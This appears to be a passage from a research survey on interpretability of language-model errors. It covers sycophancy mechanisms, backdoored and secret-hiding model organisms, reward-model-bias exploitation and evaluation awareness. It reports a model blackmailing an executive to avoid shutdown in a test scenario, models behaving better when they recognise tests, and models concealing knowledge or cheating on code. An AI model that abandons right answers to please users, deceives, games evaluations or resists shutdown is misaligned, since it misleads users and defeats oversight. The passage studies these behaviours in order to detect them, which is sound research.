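A model can get a two-step question wrong even when it recalls both facts. To complete "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is", the model has to get from Mozart to his mother, Maria, and from her to Leopold. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) examined 568 questions of this type, all about people, in Llama-2-7B, and compared the right answer with two likely mistakes. The right answer ranked highest of the three in 52.3% of cases, the intermediate person (Maria) in 42.4%, and the first person's own relative (Mozart's wife, Constanze) in 5.3%.

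These figures add up to 100% because the comparison covers only three names, so 52.3% isn't the model's accuracy over its whole vocabulary. The paper is also unclear about how questions were selected, since it describes keeping only those whose two-step answer was correct, yet nearly half of the 568 answers are wrong. Presumably the researchers kept questions for which the model could answer each step separately. If so, it's fair to say the model knew both facts, but that doesn't show it had combined them.

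Yu and colleagues divide recalling a single fact into four stages. At the name, MLP blocks add information about the person, and attention extracts some of it. At the relation word and the last position, MLP blocks add more information, and then attention and MLP blocks extract the fact that the relation specifies. The failures occur in this last stage, which they call relation attribute extraction.

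The hidden state at "mother" can't depend on the later word "spouse", so it is the same as in the prompt "Mozart's mother is". By the late layers, it therefore already favours "Maria". In failed runs, the last position draws heavily on this state at around layer 28, which leaves only layers 28 to 31 to find Maria's husband. Those layers raise the score of "Leopold", but the information copied from "mother" raises the score of "Maria" more.

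A trace of this mistake would show a correct intermediate result that stays too strong. An intermediate result is normally a poor competitor to use when calculating a margin, but "Maria" is suitable here because it is also the model's wrong answer. A researcher would need to follow both names at the word "mother" and at the last position.

If the intermediate fact appears in too late a layer, passing it back to an earlier one should help. Yu and colleagues added a component that takes information from layer 6 and above after an ordinary run and feeds it back into layer 6. The model then runs again. They trained only this component, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of two-step questions rose from 8.8% to 42.7%.

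The comparison was with the original model, so the gain also includes the benefit of training on the task and running the layers twice. Training a similar component without access to the late layers would help separate these effects. An arithmetic test on an older Llama model somewhat supports their explanation. Adding the component at layer 6 raised accuracy from 67.1% to 93.2%, and the benefit shrank steadily as they placed it higher in the network.

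### Stopping early or contrasting layers

The two best-known fixes based on the logit lens use an earlier layer in opposite ways. One stops the model before late layers can make its answer worse, while the other, DoLa, favours answers whose probability rises most in the late layers.

Wynn and colleagues stop the model at the first layer where the most likely label has a probability above a threshold. They never stop in the first half of the network, because the early layers are often overconfident in wrong answers. If no layer reaches the threshold, the model answers again without the examples in the prompt. The researchers choose the threshold on a separate calibration dataset. The method then guarantees a fixed limit on how much worse the answers are with examples of mixed quality than with no examples, on average over new questions of the same kind.

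This guarantee doesn't depend on the middle layers having better answers. If the threshold is too high for any layer to reach, the model ignores the examples, so they can't do harm. The guarantee also holds only on average, not for each answer. The better evidence for stopping early is that it beat the full model on misleading prompts, over a broad range of thresholds, on most of the datasets tested. In some cases, though, a threshold that protected against false examples also lost part of the benefit of true ones.

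DoLa, introduced by Chuang and colleagues, compares each token's final probability with its probability at an earlier layer:

score(v) = log( p_final(v) / p_early(v) )

It picks the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from the last layer's, and ignores tokens that are very unlikely at the last layer. The reasoning is that factual knowledge enters in the late layers, so the probability of a right answer may be rising quickly there even if it is still lower than a wrong answer's at the last layer.

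Suppose the final probabilities are 40% for Canberra and 50% for Sydney. The two repairs then give different answers depending on the earlier readout.

| Earlier readout (Canberra, Sydney) | Answer if the model stops there | Final probability divided by earlier one | DoLa's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 30% | Sydney | 8 and 1.7 | Canberra |
| 60%, 20% | Canberra | 0.7 and 2.5 | Sydney |
| 1%, 1% | Tie | 40 and 50 | Sydney |

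DoLa corrects the mistake only when Canberra's probability rises in the late layers, and stopping early corrects it only when Canberra was ahead at an earlier layer. If the probabilities of both cities rise together from near zero, neither method helps.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, ACL 2025) tested DoLa on ten models, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and FACTOR, which tests whether a model prefers the true continuation of a news text. The table gives accuracy without and with DoLa.

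| Model | TruthfulQA | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 26% → 32% | 58% → 63% |
| Llama 2 7B | 29% → 29% | 72% → 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% → 32% | 76% → 76% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23% → 26% | 51% → 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% → 32% | 76% → 76% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39% → 37% | 69% → 68% |
| OLMo 7B | 25% → 25% | 67% → 67% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37% → 34% | 83% → 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% → 35% | 85% → 86% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% → 39% | 82% → 82% |

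The original study reported results only for the first Llama family, where DoLa works best. Only Llama 7B improved clearly on both tests. These figures also favor DoLa, because Da Silva and colleagues report the best result from a search over its settings.

They also found a scoring flaw in the original study, which had added up DoLa's raw scores as if they were log-probabilities. This can favour or penalise an answer because of its length. On a TruthfulQA measure that allows several right answers, the flaw made Llama 7B appear to improve from 41% to 64%. With proper probabilities, it improved to 52%.

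Their traces suggest why DoLa often fails. On TruthfulQA, the probabilities of the right and wrong answers were both low in the early layers and began to rise sharply at the same layer. This resembles the last row of the worked example, where contrasting the layers leaves the order unchanged. The traces also don't show the right answer leading at an earlier layer. The right answer can still be a close competitor at the end, as in the near misses Rana found, where a model failed an open question but chose correctly from a list.

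## Sycophancy: when a user's stated opinion displaces the right answer

A model that correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia may answer "Sydney" if the user adds "I believe the answer is Sydney". Sycophancy means giving an answer because the user favours it, when the model would answer differently if the user stated no opinion. It is easier to trace than most mistakes because researchers can get both the right and the wrong answer from nearly identical prompts.

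Researchers usually ask the model each question twice, once on its own and once with a wrong opinion added. Most studies use multiple-choice questions and compare the scores of the option letters just before the model answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) also records how far the scores move towards the suggested letter, which captures pressure too weak to change the answer. In some prompts the suggestion comes from the user, and in others it comes from a stranger or a note on a desk. These variants are useful because just mentioning a letter might raise its score. If the note had as much effect as the user, deference to the user would be a poor explanation.

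### A turning point near layer 19

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) placed a user's wrong opinion before questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Seven open models, most with around 7 billion parameters, chose the user's wrong option 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%). These rates somewhat overstate sycophancy because they include questions where the model would have chosen that option anyway.

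Whether users called themselves novices or experts made little difference in six of the models, changing the rate by at most 3.5 percentage points, but it changed the rate by 7.2 points in the seventh, Pythia 6.9B. Attributing the opinion to someone else ("they believe") lowered the rate in every model, by 5 to 26 points depending on the model and the claimed expertise. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models don't represent expertise, because the hidden states for novices and experts overlapped in a projection onto the directions with the most variance. But such a projection discards most of the hidden state, and the discarded part could still encode expertise. In the study of Llama-3.3-70B described earlier, a probe could detect a conversation partner's expertise.

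To follow the answer through the layers, they defined a Decision Score for each option x:

DS(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min + ε)

Here l_x is the option's logit under the logit lens, l_min and l_max are the lowest and highest logits among the four options, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the logits are 3 for Canberra, 5 for Sydney, 1 for Perth and 2 for Hobart. Canberra's score is (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.5 and Sydney's is 1. Dividing all four logits by the same number leaves the scores unchanged, so normalisation doesn't distort them the way it distorts margins. But logits of 0.03, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.02 would also give 0.5 and 1, even though the lens would barely distinguish the cities.

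In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion made little difference to the scores in the first ten layers. The scores with and without it diverged between layers 16 and 19, and Wang and colleagues put the point where the user's answer becomes dominant at about layer 19. In Qwen2.5-7B, the shift came at layer 22.

When the prompt included the opinion, the right answer never gained a strong lead at any layer, as noted in the paper. The word "overridden" therefore doesn't fit the curves, because it implies that the model first computes the right answer and then replaces it. An override should look more like the results Halawi and colleagues got with false demonstrations, where accuracy was higher in the middle layers than at the end.

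Wang and colleagues also describe a later stage in which the model's internal representations diverge. They measured the KL divergence between the lens's outputs with and without the opinion, and report a peak around layer 23 in Llama. That timing is doubtful because the same measure stayed negligible until about layer 24 in a related comparison, and they give layer 32, the last one, as the peak for their patching experiment. The measure also compares lens outputs, so it would miss any earlier difference that the lens doesn't decode.

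Patching at layer 32 can't show where sycophancy begins, because a patch at the last layer succeeds almost automatically. Copying states from the plain runs reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36%. Copying in the opposite direction raised agreement to 47%, close to the 46% to 49% measured when users stated an opinion and claimed expertise.

### The opinion arrives before the answer

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the opinion's effect in earlier layers. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on science, medicine and engineering questions from MMLU. They kept only questions that each model answered correctly when no opinion was given, even after they moved the right answer to another letter or position. Llama changed its answer on 32.8% of these questions in response to at least one wrong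 opinion. The researchers traced only the questions where the answer changed.

In Llama, the logit lens gave each of the four answer letters a probability near 25% until layer 16, counting only those letters. The probability of the right answer then rose sharply in runs without a user opinion, while the probability of the user's answer rose sharply in runs with one. Judging by the lens alone, the opinion has no effect before layer 17.

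Patching points to an earlier layer, but interpreting that result requires a control. Suppose option D is Canberra and option B is Sydney. The model answers D to the plain question and B when the user favours B. In the control, the user states no opinion, but the researchers swap the two labels so that B stands for Canberra. The model's answer again changes from D to B, this time correctly.

Chen and colleagues copied the last position's hidden state from the plain run into each of the other two runs, one layer at a time, and measured how far the answer moved back towards D. In the label-swapped run, copying had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17, so the letter of the answer reaches the last position at about layer 17. In the run with the user's opinion, copying began to restore D at around layer 12. Something that favours the user's answer is therefore present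 at the last position about five layers before the letter of the answer arrives there.

The logit lens misses it, as it would miss the "largest city" feature in the earlier eight-layer example.

The answer arrives similarly late in the other two models, after layer 17 of 32 in Mistral and layer 27 of 42 in Gemma. For each of the three models, any threshold between 0.050 and 0.131 on the patching score gives the same layer.

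### Opinion heads and answer retrieval heads

Chen and colleagues then patched the output of one attention head at a time. From layer 17 onward in Llama, the heads with large effects in the label-swapped run also had large effects in the run with an opinion (the correlation was 0.85). They call these answer retrieval heads, because they bring the chosen option to the last position whether or not the user has stated an opinion. In the earlier layers, a small group of heads, the opinion heads, had large effects only when the user stated an opinion.

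Probes on the heads' outputs support this division. When the user stated an opinion, the opinion heads strongly encoded the user's answer but not the right one. The retrieval heads encoded the right answer when the user stated no opinion and the user's answer when the user stated one, so they still work but retrieve a different option.

To test the opinion heads, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with those from the plain run and, separately, removed heads by setting their outputs to zero. The table gives the share of answers that still followed the user after replacement. By design, this share was 100% before replacement. The last two columns show the largest changes in accuracy from removing a single head.

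| Model | Still following the user after replacement | Largest gain with an opinion | Largest loss without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.0% (10 heads) | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

In Llama, removing a few heads together eliminated most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy on plain questions. In the other two models, sycophancy is spread across more heads.

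The evidence largely rules out the possibility that the opinion heads simply copy repeated text. The user writes "I believe the answer is (B)", and the model's reply begins with "I believe the answer is (", so a head that continues repeated text would supply "B" without treating it as anyone's opinion. To test this, Chen and colleagues had users describe their answer without naming it, such as by calling hydrogen the lightest element. Eight of Llama's ten strongest opinion heads were the same as with the original prompts. Eight of ten also matched on trivia questions without letters, and again when the user objected only after the model had answered. None of the ten behaved like a standard copying head on random text.

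A further test suggests that the opinion heads carry a pointer to the user's answer, not the answer itself. The researchers copied a head's output from one trivia question into an unrelated one. A retrieval head's output made the first question's wrong answer much more likely, while an opinion head's output had about a fifth of that effect. The smaller effect would make sense if opinion heads carry something like "the option the user named", which would mean little in another prompt.

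Other methods give later layers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) pushed hidden states along a sycophancy direction in three open models and found the strongest effect around layer 20 in each. This is consistent with an opinion arriving at layer 12, because a push can have its strongest effect at a later layer than the one where the opinion first arrives.

### "Are you sure?"

Users can also get a model to change a right answer without suggesting another. When Chen and colleagues replaced the stated opinion with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", only four of Llama's ten strongest early heads were the same as before. Some of the others had counteracted the change of answer when the user named an option, but promoted it when the user only expressed doubt.

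After the objection, probes could still recover the model's original right answer from several of these heads. The researchers infer that the heads suppress it. That is plausible, but the right answer also appears in the model's first reply, so a head that attends to that reply would encode the answer whether or not it suppresses it. Measuring whether the head's output lowers the right letter's score would be a more direct test. Doubt alone changed 38.6% of the known answers in Llama, 10.7% in Mistral and 0.8% in Gemma, where there were too few cases to analyse.

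In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of doubt in two smaller models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, using the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. They trained linear probes to distinguish conversations where the model abandoned a right answer from those where it kept it. In Gemma, the residual-stream probe was most accurate at layer 15, reaching 99.6%. The probe would be useful as a warning only if it reads a position before the second reply begins, because once the model has written "You are absolutely correct to question me!", the probe could simply recognise the concession.

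Steering along the probes' directions gives a better idea of which parts matter. The table shows the share of initially right answers that became wrong after the user objected.

| Change to the model | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Push on selected attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Random push on attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
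| Push on MLP blocks | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Push on the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

The residual-stream probe was almost perfect in Gemma, but pushing along its direction didn't reduce sycophancy. Pushing on selected attention heads worked better in both models, though part of the gain in Llama may have come simply from disturbing the heads, since random pushes helped too. In one case, the steered Gemma still apologised and said the user was right to object, but then repeated its correct answer, so an apology is not a reliable sign that the answer has changed.

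Genadi and colleagues also compared their directions with a known direction for truthfulness. Steering towards truthfulness made both the first and second answers more accurate, but did little to stop the model from abandoning right answers. Giving a right answer and keeping it under pressure therefore seem to depend on partly different directions.

### Pressure from several models

In some AI systems, models read one another's answers before deciding. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 400 humanities questions that it had answered correctly with more than 80% confidence. They added arguments for a single wrong answer, mostly attributed to a jury of three other models. The arguments appeared as a user's message, the model's own earlier replies (the assistant role) or the output of a software tool. Juries were either "strong", arguing persuasively, or "weak",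 arguing badly on purpose.

The table shows eight of the twelve conditions. Yield is the share of right answers that became wrong. The onset layer is the first of at least three consecutive layers where the lens puts the wrong answer ahead by more than 0.03. The last column gives the accuracy of a probe on the last layer, trained to read the right letter from runs without pressure.

| Source of pressure | Yield | Onset layer | Probe accuracy |
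|---|---|---|---|
| Tool output, weak jury | 99.75% | 14 | 0.5% |
| Tool output, strong jury | 98% | 16 | 0.8% |
| Assistant role, strong jury | 97.75% | 17 | 1.5% |
| User message, strong anonymous jury | 81% | 17 | 18.3% |
| User message, strong named jury | 75.75% | 17 | 18.8% |
| User's own assertion | 44% | None | 35.5% |
| Strong arguments, no claim of agreement | 35.75% | None | 63% |
| Weak arguments, no claim of agreement | 10.25% | None | 88.5% |

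In user messages, most of the effect came from a closing statement that all three models agree. Without it, the same strong arguments had a yield of only 35.75%.

Kumarappan and Mujoo treat probe accuracy below 25% as a sign that pressure actively replaces the right answer in the hidden state, but a simpler explanation is that the probe reads the model's upcoming output instead of the truth. It could have learned to do this because, in the training runs, the right letter was also the letter the model was about to output. In most rows, the probe's accuracy is close to 100% minus the yield, as we would expect from a probe that reads the output.

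No condition with a yield below 50% has an onset layer, but this may reflect how the rule defines onset. If the rule uses the average readout over all questions, the right answer will stay ahead whenever the model keeps most of its answers under pressure, even if the wrong answer takes over at layer 17 in the questions where the answer changed.

The patching results are stronger evidence. Copying the last position's hidden state from runs without pressure had no effect at layers 10 to 12. It recovered 38% of the lost probability of the right answer at layer 14, 87% at layer 16 and about 97% from layer 18 onward. Recovery at late layers is expected, but where it begins is informative. It fits the range in which Chen and colleagues found the opinion and then the answer arriving in the same model. Patching attention outputs in this range had an effect, but patching MLP outputs had no detectable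 effect.

Researchers often blame sycophancy on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people rate highly. Kumarappan and Mujoo also tested base models, which lack this training. On matched questions, base models gave in at least as often as their chat versions in 10 of 12 comparisons across four model families. Chen and colleagues found seven of Llama's ten strongest opinion heads in its base version. But the effects of the chat model's ten strongest opinion heads were more than twice as large as in the base model, while the retrieval heads hardly differed. Later training may strengthen the response to a single stated opinion without creating it, and it doesn't make models more vulnerable to every kind of pressure.

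### Does the model register that the user is wrong?

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, uses the example of a model agreeing that Sydney is Australia's capital. The model may fail to detect the error, or it may detect it and agree anyway. Pandey argues for the second explanation, based on twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

The study first finds the attention heads whose outputs differ most between right and wrong user opinions, in prompts that end with "Am I correct?". It then finds the heads whose outputs differ most between true and false statements with no user involved. The two lists share 40% to 87% of their heads, depending on the model, with a median of 67%. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads are the same. The models therefore seem to use many of the same heads to process a false claim, whether or not it comes from a user.

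Setting those 13 heads to zero raised Gemma's rate of agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on true-or-false questions went from 69% to 70%. This is good evidence that the heads normally help prevent Gemma from agreeing with wrong opinions. It is weaker evidence about why Gemma still agreed 28% of the time with the heads intact. In those cases, the error signal may have been too weak, or it may have been present but overridden by something else. Comparing the signal's strength when Gemma agreed and when it didn't would help separate these explanations.

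The effect also differs between models. In Qwen3-8B, removing the shared heads lowered a measure of agreement by 61 points. But the model's true-or-false accuracy stayed at 50%, which is no better than guessing, so the result can't show that it kept its knowledge.

Pandey also compares Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base weights but newer training. Agreement with wrong opinions fell from 39% to 3.5%, while the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. The paper concludes that training masked the mechanism without removing it. However, a model has to detect errors to correct its users, so these heads should also remain after training that does fix sycophancy.

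In the study's logit-lens traces, the right answer seems to be ahead at first and then fall behind. At each layer, Pandey measured how strongly the readout favoured the right verdict, then took the difference between the average for cases where the model resisted and the average for cases where it gave in. In Gemma-2-2B, this difference peaked at 20.1 at layer 19 of 26 and fell to 8.9 at the end. In Mistral-7B, it fell from 6.6 to 3.5. In Llama-3.1-70B, it was largest at the last layer.

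A falling difference between the two averages doesn't show that the model ever favoured the right answer in the cases where it gave in. Suppose the averages are +15 for resisting and −5 for giving in at layer 19, then +5 and −4 at the final layer. The difference falls from 20 to 9, but the average for giving in favours the wrong answer at both layers. Plotting the two averages separately would show whether this is what happened.

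### When the model reasons before answering

All these traces stop at a single answer token. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed the two competing answers while models wrote out their reasoning. They tested three closed and three open models on about 3,100 questions with known answers and a similar number of opinion questions. For the questions with known answers that each model got right without an opinion in the prompt, the table shows how often the model switched its answer after the prompt included "I think the answer might be" followed by a wrong answer.

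| Model | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 25.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 14.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% |

Reasoning helped every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In most cases, attributing the suggestion to a Stanford professor made the models switch more often. For Qwen without reasoning, the rate rose from 38.3% to 83.9%. Wang and colleagues found that third-person opinions have less effect, but their wording differed only in who held the belief, while Feng and colleagues compared a tentative user with a named authority.

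For the three open models, they trained a tuned lens and measured

ΔL = logit(answer without the opinion) − logit(answer the user favours)

At the first token of the reply, ΔL was higher when the prompt asked for reasoning. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign of a weaker pull towards the user's answer. The comparison is hard to interpret because a model about to reason doesn't output an answer letter next. Both letters may have low scores at that point, which could shrink the gap between them for reasons unrelated to sycophancy.

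They next divided each piece of reasoning into ten parts and measured ΔL along the way. ΔL moved gradually towards the original answer when reasoning corrected a sycophantic answer, and away from it when reasoning introduced sycophancy. The researchers sorted the cases by final answer, so the curves had to end on the corresponding side, and their gradual movement is more informative than where they ended.

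The paper concludes that the input doesn't determine sycophancy in advance. That is too strong, because the researchers always took the most likely next token, so the same prompt should produce the same reasoning and answer. A safer conclusion is that the early readouts don't reliably show how the reasoning will end.

The written text often doesn't show the change. Most corrected answers came with reasoning that didn't address the user's suggestion. In sycophantic answers to questions with a known solution, the reasoning most often supported another answer, or none, and the response then switched abruptly to the user's option.

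### Unused, never retrieved or redirected

These studies support different accounts of what happens to the right answer. It may reach the last position but be outweighed there by the user's answer, or it may never reach that position. A third possibility is that the user's opinion causes the heads that would have retrieved the right answer to retrieve the user's option instead.

Redirection has the best support when the user states an opinion. The opinion reaches the last position before any answer does, the same retrieval heads work with and without it, and their output changes from the right option to the user's. Redirection also explains why the right answer never takes a clear lead in the curves from Wang and colleagues. A result from Kumarappan and Mujoo also supports redirection. When they reset 100 features at layer 19 to the values they had without pressure, the wrong answer's probability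 fell by 21.9 points, but the right answer's rose by only 3.5. If the right answer had been a close second, it should have gained more.

A model can be redirected without losing the knowledge. In the prompts that Chen and colleagues used to compare base and chat models, the wrong claim comes after the question and its options, so the hidden states at the options are the same with or without the claim, and whatever the model had computed there is still available. When Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question, it could also have changed how the model processed the options.

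The idea that the right answer is present but gets overridden fits "Are you sure?" prompts better, because the model has already written its answer and different heads seem to act against it. Pandey's results suggest that models often detect that a claim is false, but a model could do this without retrieving the right answer, such as "Canberra".

### What an overseer could learn before the answer

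In principle, someone monitoring Llama-3.1-8B could read the user's preferred option from the opinion heads before layer 17, where the answer arrives. That alone would tell them little, because the opinion is usually clear from the prompt. They need to know whether the model would have answered differently if the user hadn't given an opinion.

Most of these designs find that out by running the same question without the opinion. An overseer who can do this could compare the two answers and wouldn't need a trace. The margin and the Decision Score for the right answer also require knowing which answer is right. ΔL doesn't, but it still requires the model's answer without the opinion. In a long conversation, it may also be hard to remove the user's view without changing the question.

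Once trained, a probe needs neither the second run nor the right answer. Pandey trained probes to recognise wrong user opinions and tested them on false statements. The probes' AUROC was 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth. Pandey estimates that a usable monitor would need about 0.9 with few false alarms. Even a perfect probe of this kind would detect only that the user is wrong and would not show whether the model is about to agree.

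Removing the opinion heads permanently would avoid the need for a warning, but users are sometimes right. Genadi and colleagues found that in TruthfulQA conversations, Gemma-3-4B responded to the user's doubt by changing a right answer to a wrong one in 21% of cases and a wrong answer to a right one in 11%. Chen and colleagues tested their opinion heads only with wrong opinions, so it is unknown how many useful corrections a model would ignore without those heads.

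## Planted behaviours: backdoors, hidden aims and concealed knowledge

Researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to misbehave, to test whether their tools would find the problem. They call the result a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. Some model organisms have a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Others are trained to pursue an aim while hiding it, or to use a fact while denying that they have it.

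Planted behaviours are harder to trace than ordinary mistakes. Suppose someone trains a model to answer "Sydney" only when the prompt contains a rare code word. On the plain prompt "The capital of Australia is", the model answers "Canberra", and the trace looks normal because nothing in the prompt triggers the backdoor. An auditor who has never seen the wrong answer doesn't know which word to compare with the right one, so they can't calculate the margin between the two.

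An auditor can get around this in two main ways. The first is to read the model's hidden states on prompts that might bring out the behaviour. The second, called model diffing, requires access to the base model (the version before fine-tuning). The auditor compares the two models on ordinary text, or compares their weights directly.

### Models that hide a word

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B to play a guessing game. Each version gives hints about one secret word but never says it. The training conversations didn't contain the word either, so the model had to infer it from the hints. In the model whose word was "smile", the logit lens gave that word a high probability at around layers 30 to 37 of 42.

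To automate this, the researchers averaged each token's probability at layer 32 over a whole reply. They then discarded the words the model had written and took the highest-scoring ones left as guesses. The table compares this with methods that use only the model's text.

| Method | Models whose word it found in at least one of ten attempts | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
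| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Starting the model's reply with a phrase such as "My secret word is" | 15% | 2% |
| The same, after three rounds of the game | 70% | 57.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| Another language model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |

The lens did better than direct questions, but a second language model given only the hints did better still. That comparison favours the second model, because the game requires the first one to give useful hints. A model with a hidden aim would not have to give such hints about it.

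A follow-up by many of the same researchers, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), added two kinds of secret. One model follows an encoded instruction without revealing it, and another answers as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. A small language model acted as the auditor and guessed each secret from a single reply. On ordinary prompts, it guessed correctly more often in most settings when it also saw the top tokens from a middle layer. Most of the useful signal came from the planted knowledge, since tokens from the base model didn't help except with the encoded instruction, which the base model can already partly decode.

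The lens was less useful when the prompt asked for the secret directly. A model can refuse such a request without retrieving the secret, so the secret may not be in the middle layers for the lens to read. Writing the start of the model's reply for it worked more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender, but no method worked well on direct questions about the secret word.

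The way researchers plant a secret can also make it too easy to find. In an earlier draft of the follow-up, the training data for the secret word contained no unrelated conversations. Cywiński and colleagues found that this biased the hidden states towards the secret and made the internal methods unrealistically effective. They fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat. The 20 models in the first study were trained only on the game, so the lens's success rates there may also be too high.

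Even without special training, models can also leave out information they have learned. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for these omitted answers inside Minerva-7B. Between 61% and 94% of the way through the network, the Jacobian lens detected them for 25 prompts and the logit lens for 21. The Jacobian lens also detected slightly more at all other depths.

### "Secretly", "trick", "reward" and "bias"

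The Jacobian lens has also detected signs of broader misbehaviour. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes tests on two deliberately misaligned models. The first had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Its developers trained it on invented documents describing ways to cheat, then with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and finally with safety training that only partly fixed the problem.

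Gurnee and colleagues gave this model 40 ordinary coding prompts and read the lens at the start of the reply. They counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" ranked in the top ten. One prompt asked for a function to check credit card numbers and mentioned no test to cheat on. When the researchers made the reply begin with "I", the lens showed "code", "request" and "prompt" in a normal comparison model, but "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick" in the misaligned one. Over all 40 prompts, the lens showed almost no deception words at that position in the comparison model.

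These words don't show that the model intended to deceive the user in those replies. They were already common after training on the documents alone, before reinforcement learning had taught the model to cheat, so the lens may partly reflect what the documents were about. However, reinforcement learning strengthened the signal and safety training weakened it, so it seems to follow the behaviour to some extent. A model trained on similar documents about refusing to cheat would be a useful control.

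The second model had learned that the automatic graders used in training are biased, for example towards recipes with chocolate. It wrote its answers to suit those biases without telling the user. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared in the lens's top 25 words, even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?". The lens did not show either word in the comparison model, nor did the logit lens show them in the misaligned one.

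This is encouraging, because the arithmetic question has nothing to do with the planted aim. But the same two words might also appear in a model that knows about the graders' biases without trying to exploit them. The researchers also knew which words to count. An auditor who didn't would have to notice them among more ordinary words such as "ai", "chat" and "assistant".

A readout without suspicious words is also weak evidence that a model has no misaligned behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might not pass through the part of the hidden state that the lens reads.

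### Recognising a test

Models may behave better when they recognise that someone is testing them, and they don't always say so. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being evaluated unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

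Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario where it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Early in the prompt, the Jacobian lens showed "fake" and "fictional" in the model's activations. When the researchers removed the directions for 28 such tokens, the share of replies that called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%. Part of this drop is unsurprising, because those directions also make the model more likely to write words such as "fake". The rise in blackmail attempts, from none to 13 in 180 replies, is stronger evidence and suggests that recognising the test had helped prevent them. In most of the other replies, the model still refused on ethical grounds.

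To measure how well such methods work, researchers need to know when a model has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised one, without mentioning the test or the symbol in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier hidden states. They built all their tools on the base model, so none could learn what the symbol meant.

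The table gives the AUROC for the best version of each tool, read just before the model began its reasoning. An activation oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about a hidden state.

| Test set | Jacobian lens | Linear probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
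| Triggers | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

Even these modest scores are probably too high. On BBH, the first word of the prompt predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97, so a tool can do well there without detecting awareness. Without BBH, the medians would be about 0.66, 0.53 and 0.56. The lens's result also comes from the best of 22 ways of scoring its output, and another had a median of only 0.53 at the same position.

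*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) chose from even more readouts. It trained 480 probes, using six datasets and all 80 layers of a model, and selected the one with the highest AUROC on one test.

The § symbol is also an imperfect measure of evaluation awareness. It appeared in nearly all answers to MMLU exam questions but in only 5% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests used for safety testing. The symbol's use correlated with the base model's remarks about exam-like questions (0.42), but not with remarks about someone testing its intentions (−0.09). Some of the tools' apparent errors could therefore be cases where the model was aware but didn't use the symbol. Still, telling the model that it was not being evaluated made the symbol appear in fewer than 1% of answers on all 14 test sets in that comparison, so its use doesn't depend only on the format of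 the question.

Donnelly and colleagues consider this setting easy because the model relies on obvious cues, and they conclude that none of the tools is reliable yet.

### Probes on sleeper agents

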